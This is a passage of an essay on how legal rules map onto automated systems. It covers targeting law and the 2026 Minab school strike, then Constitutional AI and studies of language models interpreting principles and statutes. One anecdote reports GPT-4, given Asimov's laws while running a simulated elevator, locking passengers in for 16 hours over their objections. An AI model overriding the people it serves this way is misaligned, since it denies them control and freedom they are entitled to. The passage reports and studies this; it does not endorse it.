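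Comparing machines with real soldiers is fairer than comparing them with perfect ones. Cameras and software have improved greatly since 2012, so the part of Sharkey's objection about sensors is weaker than it was. But the survey is mostly evidence about people who kicked a civilian or wrecked a house when they knew they shouldn't. A governor might well prevent such acts, because both the facts and the rule are clear. It would help much less in a case like Barisha, where the commander had difficulty finding out what the vehicle was. If a mistaken detector or officer gave the governor the input "military objective = true", it would apply the rule correctly to that input and permit the attack.

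The comparison also requires counting the errors made by the robot and by the soldiers. People can agree on that count for strikes on tanks and ambulances. But an American lawyer and a Red Cross lawyer would disagree about whether striking the oil tanker on its way to market was an error, so they could draw different conclusions from the same record about whether the robot did better.

### Targets that are military by nature

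Engineers can avoid much of this by replacing the legal term with a narrower one that a sensor can check. The leading candidate is the class of objects that are military by nature. Sari's example is the Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has used since 1980 to find and shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for an operator. Its makers needed a radar profile that fits missiles but not airliners. They did not have to encode Article 52, because lawyers could settle in advance that an incoming enemy missile is a military objective.

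The ICRC (2022) suggested confining autonomous weapons to such objects, limiting how long and over what area the weapons operate, and banning their use where civilians are present. Drafts of the UN text on autonomous weapons included the suggestion, but the draft report of July 2026 omitted it. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks states to put it back. It gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries troops and returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A weapon programmed to attack only tanks would not have put the bus at risk in this way.

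The narrower term is easier to apply because a tank is usually still a military objective several hours after someone switches the weapon on, whereas a requisitioned truck may not be. Tanks and submarines also look and sound unlike most civilian objects. According to the ICRC, a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon that responds to the signature of an enemy submarine, but a weapon that looks for utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers might well attack families fleeing in similar trucks.

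Schauer's two kinds of mismatch help to show the errors that the substitution can cause. Let N be the set of things that fit the weapon's profile and M the set of military objectives.

M \ N contains the military objectives that the weapon does not target, such as the hotel full of troops. Not attacking them is lawful, because Article 52 permits attacks on military objectives but does not require them. The army does give up some military advantage, and against an enemy that fights from pickups and apartment blocks, the loss may be large enough that commanders press for a wider profile. The ICRC says the restriction matches most current practice, but it also reports a trend towards more kinds of target.

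N \ M contains the things that fit the profile but are not military objectives at that moment. A tank on a plinth in a town square is one example, and a burnt-out tank in a village may be another, since destroying it again would gain nothing. The profile covers only one of the four ways to pass the first test, and it does not cover the second test at all. It also does not show who is near the tank.

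A profile also has to identify the particular object in front of the sensor correctly. Sari points out that even if everyone agrees that mobile rocket launchers are military by nature, a given object may still be a lorry. He argues that the duty to verify a target concerns the specific object that the weapon will strike, so an operator who has chosen only a category cannot fully meet that duty when switching the weapon on. The ICRC holds that humans must judge all possible strikes at that point, and must therefore restrict the weapon enough to make that possible. The disagreement matters most for weapons that search for a long time over a large area. For a gun that protects one ship from missiles for ten minutes, both approaches would probably lead to the same precautions. In June 2026, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published scenarios for working out how the law applies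 to autonomous weapons in different situations, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published a research*.

"Military by nature" has borderline cases too, though fewer of them. A pickup with a machine gun bolted to the back was built as a civilian vehicle, and armies now fly the same small drones that photographers buy. The restriction would also have made no difference at Barisha, because it applies to weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, and the ICRC's paper expressly excludes tools that advise a human commander.

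### Why a score does not measure legal doubt

When a detector returns "truck, 0.99", the number is its confidence that the object is a truck. The doubt in Article 52 is about whether the truck is a military objective, which the number does not measure.

Training a detector on army trucks would bring the two questions closer, but its scores could still be misleading. Suppose it flags 95% of army trucks and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, 95% of its alarms are correct, so a score of 0.95 for each alarm would be calibrated. The army then uses it on a road where 20 of every 1,000 trucks are military. The detector flags 19 of those 20 and 49 of the other 980, so only 19 of its 68 alarms, or 28%, are correct, although each still has a score of 0.95.

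An analyst who knew the traffic on that road could correct the figure to 0.28, but the corrected figure would still differ from legal doubt in several ways.

Attackers have a duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. A program might give a warehouse a score of 0.9 on the basis of one picture or after two days of observation. In the first case, a drone could perhaps watch for another hour, and attacking without that hour might be unlawful. In the second, there may be nothing more to find out. The score does not show how much observation it is based on. The US manual's examples of feasible precautions include checking how reliable the information is, consulting no-strike lists and gathering more information, all of which concern the evidence behind a score.

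The kind of evidence matters as well. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional story about real technology, software classifies people loading crates as "military-aged males" from their size and gait. Suppose that this label were always right and that 60% of the men of that age in the town were fighters. The program could then correctly assign each of them a 0.6 probability of being a fighter. Under the US manual, age and sex alone are still "speculative and insufficient" for treating a man as a target. A commander needs some information about the particular man, such as what he is doing.

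The required certainty also varies from one attack to another. The considerations in the US manual resemble the harms from false alarms and misses that determine the marketplace's threshold. A military could in principle estimate these harms for each strike and compute a threshold the same way. But it would have to assign numerical values to civilian lives and soldiers' lives, and the US manual sets no number, by design. Under the treaty, an attacker in doubt about a house must also presume that it is civilian, however harmful a miss would be. According to Nasu and Watts, Norway's manual allows the importance of the attack to affect how much doubt is tolerable, so not all parties to the treaty read the presumption that strictly.

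Finally, some doubt is about the law. A system might establish with near certainty that a tanker is carrying oil to market for an armed group. The American and the Red Cross lawyer would both accept that finding and still disagree about whether the tanker is a military objective. The presumption in Article 52 would not settle their disagreement, since it deals with doubt about how an object "is being used", and both lawyers know how the tanker is being used.

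An engineer might try to build the presumption into a weapon by making it hold fire whenever its score is low. That would protect the blurred truck and the half-hidden one, but not a farmer's truck in bright sunlight and full view of the camera, which would score 0.99.

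## The school at Minab and the meaning of a protected site

The farmer's truck has only the protection that Article 52 gives every civilian object. The law of war treats hospitals, monuments and schools differently from one another, although people often call them all "protected sites", as if one stronger rule covered them.

| Site | Main source of protection | When it can lose that protection | Emblem |
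|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Geneva Conventions of 1949 | someone uses it for acts harmful to the enemy, outside its humanitarian work, and ignores a warning to stop | red cross, red crescent or red crystal |
| Cultural property | Hague Convention of 1954 | military necessity "imperatively" requires it | blue and white shield |
| School | the general rule for civilian objects | it becomes a military objective | none |

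Treating wounded soldiers does not count as a harmful act, but firing mortars from the hospital courtyard does. Even then, the attacker must give a warning and, where appropriate, a reasonable time to comply. If a warning at noon allows six hours, the building would still have its special protection at five o'clock but could lose it by seven, even though it is a hospital at both times. The attacker would still have to weigh the expected harm to the patients.

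The Hague Convention covers property "of great importance to the cultural heritage of every people". A famous mosque probably qualifies, and a village chapel probably does not. People who agree about a building's age and history may still disagree about its importance. A 1999 protocol narrows the exception for states that have joined it. They may attack cultural property only if its function has made it a military objective and they have no feasible alternative.

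Schools have no such regime. The doubt rule in Article 52 lists schools, houses and places of worship as examples of objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes. In the Safe Schools Declaration of 2015, governments promised to do more to keep soldiers out of schools, but the declaration is not a treaty.

### From rules to database entries

Military planners cannot reread the conventions for every building, so they keep a no-strike list. Analysts enter each protected place with its name, coordinates and a category such as "medical" or "education", and planners check proposed targets against it. The list is quick to use because it leaves out most of the law. An entry for a hospital does not normally show whether someone has fired from the courtyard or whether a warning has expired.

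A place missing from the list may still be a civilian object. A planner who took its absence as permission to attack would commit a version of Tobia's Nonappearance Fallacy.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the US database of targets and gives each one a "basic encyclopedia" entry, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, maintains a target list that officials have compiled over decades. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, military experts said that a site identified as a school would have come off that list.

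Both lists record what a place was when somebody last checked it. If K(x, h) is the true category of site x at time h, and u is the time of the last check, then the recorded category is

R(x, h) = K(x, u),

assuming that the check was right. The record stays correct only if the site has not changed category between u and h. Suppose, as an invented figure, that 1% of sites change each year. After ten years without a check, about 96 of 1,000 entries would be wrong (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and after twenty years about 182. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some American target data was 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a report in the Los Angeles Times.

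The harm depends on which list is out of date. If a closed school still has a no-strike entry after soldiers move in, the attacker loses an opportunity, but if a former barracks still has a target entry after children move in, the attacker may kill them. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March 2026, cites the American bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade in 1999, when planners reportedly used an outdated map. The embassy had moved, so a no-strike entry at its old address would have protected the wrong building.

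### The building in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. According to Just Security's analysis, between 170 and 264 pupils were present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12.

The death toll is disputed. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July, cites Iranian state media for a count of 168 children and 14 adults, while AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* cites the same media for a total of 168 people. Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people died, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The organization matched some of the names on lists of victims with details on body bags and caskets. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders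 Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead and independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children.

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Just Security, drawing on satellite images and press reports, describes how the owners fenced it off from the base and removed the watchtowers some time between 2013 and 2016. They also opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The school had a colourful website, according to Reuters's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. A nearby clinic on the same site got its own wall between 2022 and 2023, according to NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more targets than earlier reported*.

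The DIA's entry still listed the building as part of the military installation. CENTCOM officers reportedly used that entry to produce the strike coordinates without checking it against current images or intelligence.

At least one analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder adds that analysts reviewed the building several times without anyone updating the database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry, and its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

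Cohen reports that databases also carried more general notices that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Senior commanders reportedly bypassed these notices, and two sources gave "expediency" as the reason, in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. According to Common Dreams, which summarises an earlier CNN report, the notices indicated that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". American doctrine has an optional step, target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether CENTCOM used it here.

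The Decoder says The New York Times reported that the images used for the strike were seven years old. That would date them to about 2019, at least three years after the conversion. If so, they probably already showed the fence and the entrances, and a newer image might not have helped a planner who trusted the site's category. The analyst who noticed the change in 2019 had looked at the site and questioned the category.

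### What Maven may have contributed

The Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, combines images, sensor data and intelligence to help staff find and rank targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets in the Iran campaign. The system included Anthropic's language model Claude and, according to The Decoder, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026), however, reports that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest and does not directly create targets.

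None of this establishes that Maven selected the school. Semafor's sources blamed people, and its article notes that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the IRGC compound was a fixed site that had probably been on the list for years. But heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* cites media reports that Maven carried over the wrong classification from the database. In September, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's internal investigation had found outdated intelligence, late updates of satellite images and excessive trust in AI, according to Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), a summary in a Russian newspaper.

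These accounts are compatible. People could have made the original error, and others could have trusted it more because it reached them through software. Just Security raised this possibility in March, writing that Maven may have given the old classification "a false aura of analytical confidence", although officials had called an AI error unlikely.

"Excessive trust in AI" could describe any of three cases, so it matters which kind of program planners trusted. If Maven just copied the DIA's category, no learned category was involved, and a better image classifier could have helped only if someone had connected it to the decision. If a detector examined the building and labelled it military, its training and score would need explaining. If Maven ranked the compound as urgent without examining the building, planners may have mistaken a high priority for a recent check.

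The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its findings. An officer from outside CENTCOM submitted a version of the report in April, according to lawmakers whom Cohen cites. In May, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). By early July, the military had not ordered the DIA's usual in-depth review of the intelligence. One source told CNN that the review and the investigation could have run at the same time, while a US official said that the investigation was meant to replace the review. When AP reported on the UN's conclusions in September, the administration still had not released the findings or directly accepted responsibility.

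### Intending to hit the building and intending to hit a school

The missiles seem to have hit where they were aimed. A researcher who studies war damage from satellite data found that the strikes clustered inside the walled compound, with no craters in the surrounding neighbourhood, according to an AP report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and rejected the explanation that a missile meant for the IRGC compound had strayed.

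The planners could have chosen the building deliberately without intending to hit a school, if they believed that it was a naval facility. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, opens by saying that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building", which readers could easily take to mean either that it intended to hit a school or only that it intended to hit that building. The passages he quotes from the mission are more exact. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and held that the attackers had acted wilfully, in the sense of recklessly.

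The White House and the State Department rejected the findings. Six months earlier, Just Security's analysis had also doubted that the strike was a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a conviction for attacking civilian objects requires intent and knowledge, so a mistake based on an outdated entry does not qualify if nobody involved knew that the building was a school. The analysis still found the strike hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, because the site was fixed, the planners had access to images of it, and the conversion was visible even in unclassified images. It suggested that individuals could be punished under American military law for dereliction of duty, which does not require intent to hit a school.

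The two assessments differ partly because they use different mental standards and partly because of when they appeared. In March, CNN had not yet reported the bypassed warnings. Those warnings make recklessness easier to argue, since a commander who knows that a list contains old intelligence knows that some entries may be wrong. They do not show that anyone knew which entries were wrong. What those directing the attack knew may also have changed during it. According to Just Security, three missiles hit the compound, and the second struck a prayer room where the principal had moved pupils after the first. Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the target between strikes. Amann and Dannenbaum continued the legal debate in November in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (2026).

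The doubt rule alone could do little to protect the school, because an officer who reads "naval facility" does not think a school is involved. The presumption helps only after someone has carried out the duty to verify, or has at least treated an old entry as a reason for doubt.

### What a current image could have shown

The building had classrooms, teachers and pupils. Every competent speaker would have called it a school, and Hart would have put it in the core of the term. The mismatch came from a change in the world after someone assigned the label, not from open texture. The officers who prepared the strike also lacked the deciding fact in their input, because the analyst's note was in another system.

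A classifier that compared satellite images from before 2013 with one from 2026 could have detected much of the change. At xView's resolution of 30 cm per pixel, a painted court of 28 by 15 metres covers about 93 by 50 pixels and a three-metre entrance is ten pixels wide, but a child is a pixel or two across. The blue and pink walls would be hard to see from directly above.

A sports court is a weak proxy for a school, because military bases have them too. The new fence and separate entrances would be better evidence that the building no longer belonged to the base, though a fence might also surround an ammunition store. A program could reasonably conclude that the building was probably no longer part of the base and might be a school, which the website could then have confirmed. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want an automatic comparison with public services such as Google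 Maps, with people reviewing any discrepancy.

Accuracy figures for Maven's detectors do little to show how well this would work. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data published in 2024, puts accuracy in recognising objects at about 60% for Maven and 84% for human analysts. Those figures are old, and recognising an object is a different task from noticing that a building has changed its function.

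CENTCOM has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Suppose a program checks the invented list of 1,000 targets, 96 of them outdated, and flags 90% of the outdated entries and 5% of the sound ones. Reviewers would get about 131 sites to examine, 86 of them outdated, and the program would miss about 10 outdated entries. This would be a good use of a classifier, because the program would prompt someone to look again without itself deciding what the site is. But commanders at the start of the Iran war already had warnings about old intelligence and bypassed them. More warnings would help only if nobody could strike a flagged target until someone had checked it.

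Even a perfect description of the building's exterior would leave its use partly unknown. Soldiers might store weapons in a basement, or a school might have closed the previous week. Some facts missing from an image are also legally irrelevant. Children of IRGC members attended the school, but the AP report in The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes the conclusion that neither this nor the nearby IRGC facilities changed the school's status as a civilian object.

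### A school with soldiers in the gym

In an invented town, children have lessons every morning in a school near the front. A platoon sleeps in the gym at night and keeps mortar rounds in a locked classroom. A planner who knew everything about the building could still have trouble deciding how to treat it.

People would still call it a school, but that would not settle its legal status. The platoon's use could make it a military objective if attacking it offered a definite military advantage. Lawyers might disagree about whether the gym and the classrooms are one object or two. If they are two, the gym may be a military objective while the classrooms remain civilian. Even if they are one, the attacker must still weigh the expected harm to the pupils, so an attack at night might be lawful when one in the morning would not be.

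It is also unclear how much use counts as an effective contribution to military action. A soldier who charges a phone in the staff room does not make one, while a battalion headquarters plainly does. A lookout who spends an hour on the roof each morning falls somewhere in between. An officers' academy raises a different problem. People call it a school, but it trains soldiers, so one could argue that it is not "normally dedicated to civilian purposes".

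Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth claimed that Iran used schools for attacks, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The doubt rule requires evidence about the particular school in question, and Hegseth's claim would not provide it even if it were true of some schools. If soldiers fired from 5 schools in a district of 100, an attacker who treated all 100 as military objectives would be wrong about the other 95.

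A camera over the invented town might record children at nine in the morning and army trucks at midnight. A classifier could label both pictures correctly and, as it should, send the site to a planner. Further surveillance could show how many soldiers sleep in the gym, but the planner would need a legal judgment about whether their presence is enough to make it a military objective. That judgment could also become outdated if the soldiers left. If the platoon moved out on Tuesday with no plans to return, the gym would normally be a civilian object again on Wednesday, even if the database still listed it as a barracks.

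## Written principles for language models

A language model can be given the rule itself, whereas the detector at the park gate had only a fixed list of labels. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) reports that in 2023 an Iowa school district had to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts", and used ChatGPT to screen its entire catalogue instead of having people review every book. The district could ask ChatGPT about the law's own words, so it did not need a label set or a collection of forbidden books to train on.

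The model still has a learned category. It learned how "depict" is used from a vast amount of text, and this affects its answer about whether a novel depicts sex if the love scene ends before any is described. Another model may have learned a slightly different use.

### How developers train models on principles

Developers also write rules for the models themselves. The best-known method is Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2022. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) describe its two phases in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. In the first, a model answers potentially harmful requests. A copy of the model criticises each answer using one principle drawn at random from a list called the constitution, and the original model revises the answer. After several rounds, the developers train a new model on the revisions.

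In the second phase, the new model writes pairs of answers. A judge model, doing work that paid labellers would otherwise do, decides which answer in each pair better follows a randomly drawn principle. The developers then use these decisions to train the new model to give the preferred kind of answer more often. A principle therefore affects the finished model only through many small interpretations, most of which no person checks. If the judge sometimes takes "harm" to mean only injury and sometimes to include hurt feelings, the training signal mixes the two meanings.

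Anthropic's researchers also tried a single principle, roughly that the model should do what is "good for humanity". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo 2026) reports that the resulting model was better at detecting harmful answers than one trained on human ratings. More specific principles gave the developers more control over particular kinds of behaviour. A model has to infer what "good for humanity" means from its training data, and its developers may not find out what it inferred until they watch it in use.

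A language model can apply written principles in odd ways. He and colleagues put GPT-4 in charge of an elevator during a lockdown and gave it the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, GPT-4 wrote that imprisonment might also be a harm but that the virus was worse, and it shut the doors. After 16 simulated hours, with one passenger in tears, it still kept the doors shut.

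### Five judges and 56 rules

To measure how much such interpretations vary, He and colleagues took 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its model Claude. A judge uses the original principles to choose between two answers, for example by picking the one that most encourages freedom and equality. The researchers rewrote each principle as a requirement for a single answer, such as "Your response must support and encourage freedom".

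The researchers sampled 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. They used five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families as judges. Each judge received one rule, a user's request and ChatGPT's answer, and output yes or no for whether the answer complied with the rule. The judges applied all 56 rules to 1,000 of the conversations, and then the five most disputed rules to all 5,000.

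The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If p is the share of judges who say yes, then

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A 5–0 vote has an entropy of 0 bits, a 4–1 vote about 0.72 and a 3–2 vote about 0.97. A single dissenter produces about three quarters of the highest possible score, so a rule's average entropy depends mostly on how often the judges disagree at all.

For 20 of the 56 rules, the judges split in more than half the conversations. They split in 86% of conversations over whether an answer indicated "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and in 94% over whether it clearly recognised a right to equality and fair treatment. They split in 21% even on one of the least disputed rules, which was about respecting freedom of thought and religion.

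Five tossed coins all land the same way once in 16 tries on average, so they also "split" 94% of the time. Their average entropy would be 0.83, close to the judges' average of 0.81 for the equality rule. The judges were probably not answering at random, though, since models that each followed a consistent but different policy could produce the same figures. For example, if an answer explains how to fix a spreadsheet formula, two models that understand both the spreadsheet and the words of the rule might still disagree. One might say that the answer breaks the equality rule because it never mentions equality, and the other that it complies because nothing in it denies equality.

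The researchers' paraphrasing probably created some of this disagreement. A judge that compares two answers about spreadsheets can treat them as tied on equality, but a judge that must say whether one answer "recognises" equality has to decide how to treat an answer that doesn't mention it. But the original method has a related weakness. He et al. point out that it does not check whether a principle applies to a conversation before using it, so the judge must still prefer one spreadsheet answer on grounds irrelevant to both.

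### Telling the judges how to interpret

He and colleagues first tried to reduce the disagreement by giving all five judges the same instruction for reading the rules, without changing the rules. They adapted 12 instructions from *Reading Law*, a 2012 guide by Justice Scalia and Bryan Garner. "Narrow" told the judges to follow the ordinary meaning of the words, and "Broad" told them to serve the rule's purpose even when that conflicted with its text, much as Fuller would have wanted. Others were more technical. "Negative Implication" treats anything missing from a list as deliberately excluded, "Omitted Case" warns against stretching a rule to matters it does not cover, and "Surplus Meaning" requires every word to have some effect.

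The table gives the average entropy for the five most disputed rules.

| The answer must… | No instruction | Best instruction | Worst instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (Negative Implication) | 0.79 (Narrow) |
| desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (Surplus Meaning) | 0.71 (three tied) |
| prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (Negative Implication) | 0.67 (Omitted Case) |
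| assume little about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (Broad, among others) | 0.55 (Negative Implication) |
| show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 (Harmonization) | 0.57 (Consistent Usage) |

Most instructions increased agreement among the judges, but none was best for every rule. Negative Implication produced the most agreement on two rules and the least on another. The instructions also created new disagreements in conversations where the judges had been unanimous. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only Surplus Meaning removed more disagreement than it introduced. The best result in the table, an entropy of 0.40, still means that the judges split in between 41% and 55% of conversations.

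When the instruction was left out, all five models' answers still matched Broad more often overall in cases where Narrow and Broad led to opposite verdicts. Most models leaned towards Narrow on a few rules, though, including one about offending non-Western cultures. A developer who changes the judge model may therefore change how the constitution applies, even if its text stays the same.

The results do not show which instruction a developer should choose. Judges who favour text over purpose usually have a reason, such as a belief that legislators, not courts, should make policy. A developer who chose Negative Implication because it makes five models agree would have a much weaker reason, especially for a rule about equality, where the instruction could exclude a kind of discrimination that the drafters forgot to mention.

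### Rewriting the rule

The other remedy was to change the wording, as a legislature might amend an unclear statute. For this experiment, He and colleagues had one judge model, Qwen2.5-32B, apply each rule under all 12 instructions, so the entropy now measured disagreement among 12 readings by the same model. A smaller model proposed new wordings for five rules.

In one version, the researchers showed the smaller model some conversations that had divided the readings, asked for ten revisions at a time and kept the one with the lowest entropy. In another, they trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward

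r = 0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × similarity to the old wording.

On the 5,000 conversations, the best revisions reduced entropy from 0.265–0.413 to 0.016–0.096. For example, changing a duty to "minimize overall threats to humanity" to a duty to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" reduced its entropy from 0.413 to 0.033.

Seven people checked whether the revisions had substantially changed the rules' meaning, and most thought the selected revisions had not. Their approval was weakest for the rule on torture. The original required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, whereas the revision only forbade answers that "promote or condone" them. The spreadsheet answer opposes nothing, so it fails the original on a strict reading, but it passes the revision on any reading. The entropy of this rule fell from 0.265 to 0.027, probably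 in large part because the new version requires nothing in most conversations.

The prompted version, which had no reward for staying close to the old text, did worse. It turned a rule about long-term risks to humanity into a requirement to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges can easily agree on whether an answer contains a song. The human reviewers rejected the revision, and He and colleagues concluded that people need to review rewritten rules before anyone uses them.

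It is also unclear whether rewriting would make different models agree, because the five rewritten rules were not the five that had most divided the panel. The five models disagreed on the equality rule almost as often as if they had answered at random, but the researchers did not select it for rewriting because it was one of the most stable rules when Qwen2.5-32B read it in 12 ways. Models can each interpret a rule consistently but differently from one another.

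### Agreement and correctness

He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent judgments may still depart from what the rule's authors intended. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to the goal of consistency. They argue that the five models' splits over "humanity's benefit" reflect a moral choice on which reasonable people disagree, and that treating the splits as noise conceals that choice. They would be more worried if all five models had agreed, because the shared reading would look like the only correct one.

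They cite an experiment in which models told to be "unbiased" consistently ignored differences between groups. This fits some views of fairness, but on others, ignoring a difference can preserve an inequality, as when an employer treats a pregnant worker exactly like everyone else. Because the models were consistent, they would still have received excellent entropy scores as judges.

But a developer cannot leave every principle open. Two users who ask the same question should not get different treatment because different judge models scored the training data, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one reading to be useful. Disagreement may be most useful as a warning that the wording is unclear. The researchers describe a content moderation system in which a model judges each post under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the post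 goes to the people who write the policy, who can then clarify it.

This takes less work than asking people about every post, and it leaves the decision to those who have authority over the rule. It would miss a post that people disagreed about if all the paraphrases produced the same confident verdict, just as the recipe website's editor never received the picture of raw dough on a bagel shop's tray.

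### Asking a chatbot what a word means

Some American judges have consulted language models about disputed words in statutes and contracts. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a contractor insured for claims arising from "landscaping" installed an in-ground trampoline, and a child was injured on it. The court had to consider whether the installation was landscaping. Judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of the word and defended doing so in a concurring opinion. He argued that models can predict how ordinary people use words because they train on everything from dissertations to "gossip rags and comment threads".

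*LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) makes the same argument and notes that dictionaries have done poorly in surveys such as Tobia's. Supporters add that a model is cheap to consult and may give judges less room to pick a convenient definition. According to *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman argue that models need only be harder to misuse than the alternatives. In a later case, Newsom made the more modest claim that models could usefully supplement dictionaries.

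Purushothama and colleagues tested 15 models on 138 short insurance disputes, for each of which an earlier study had collected about 30 people's answers. They put every dispute to each model in nine wordings, such as "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?", the same question with "no or yes", and a request to agree or disagree with a statement. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of dispute and model produced the same verdict under all nine wordings. Three models each gave a single answer to all 138 disputes when asked the plain yes-or-no question.

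The test was severe. One wording asked whether the model disagreed that John was not covered, which would confuse many people. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the verdicts were unanimous in only 33% of cases. Most of the models were also small or had little training beyond predicting text. The researchers chose them because the argument for using models in court rests on how much text they were trained on.

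GPT-4 did best. It gave the same verdict under at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 of the 138 disputes. Its answers to the plain question explained 60% of the variation in people's answers, and they predicted the majority's view 83% of the time, using a threshold the researchers had set from the human data. Always answering "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. GPT-4's error rate of about one in six is lower than the one in five to one in three that Tobia estimated for dictionaries and corpora, but he used a different task, so the figures are not directly comparable.

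Some of the errors were strange. One insurance policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water "from an internal source". A sculptor filled her bathtub with paint, and it leaked through the floor. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people said the damage was covered.

Brandon Waldon and colleagues (2025) had found that small edits to a question could change a model's interpretation, although they tested only two disputes. Purushothama and colleagues warn that a lawyer could keep rewording the question until the model gave the desired answer. They also doubt Newsom's premise that a model's answer summarises how people use a word. When someone asks what "landscaping" means, the model may be imitating what people write about words, including dictionary entries, in which case the user is partly consulting a dictionary indirectly.

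Newer models seem to be better. Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026) report in *Speaking of Language* that leading commercial models are less sensitive to wording than smaller ones and track people's judgments to some extent, but can still give implausible answers. They think judges might use a model to produce arguments on both sides, as long as they check the arguments. In a case like *Snell*, this would work better than asking the model for a verdict, because the court has to give reasons that the losing side can challenge on appeal.

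Even with a model that predicted surveys perfectly, a judge would still have to decide some cases. Such a model would predict that about half of people call a canoe a vehicle, which would be useful evidence that the word alone does not settle the case.

Models may be more useful for finding open-textured terms. In *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs*, Guitton and colleagues (2025) used two models that are now very old, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, to look for them in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, and asked 12 people to assess the results. GPT-3.5 scored 0.84 and Llama 2 scored 0.67 on F1, which penalises both missed terms and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

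However, Guitton and colleagues found that the people in their study agreed little about which terms were open-textured, whereas pairs of participants in the 2024 study agreed fairly well. This disagreement makes their judgments an unreliable standard, so a score of 0.84 is hard to interpret. A drafter could still use the model's list to choose which words to discuss, since a word flagged by mistake would take up only a few minutes.

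### Deciding cases as courts do

Courts rely on past rulings as well as better wording. When a court rules that a chicken coop is a vehicle under a particular Act, later courts can compare new objects with the coop. Nicholas Caputo, a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a similar approach for AI in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024).

Caputo criticizes the practice of asking the public to vote on general principles. In one such exercise, about 1,000 American adults submitted more than 1,100 statements for a constitution that Anthropic then used to train a model. Two people can vote for the same statement and mean different things by it. Under his proposal, a person who supports a principle would see examples of its application, written by a language model, and mark the ones that fit what they had in mind. Suppose two people both want an AI to be honest, but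 only one thinks it should tell a six-year-old who asks that Father Christmas is not real. They would vote for the same principle but mark this example differently.

People can also agree about a case for different reasons. Someone who voted for honesty and someone who voted for kindness might both want the AI to tell a novelist, gently, that the third chapter is dull. Caputo takes this idea from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls such results "incompletely theorized agreements". They let people with different values agree on what to do without first agreeing on which value is more important.

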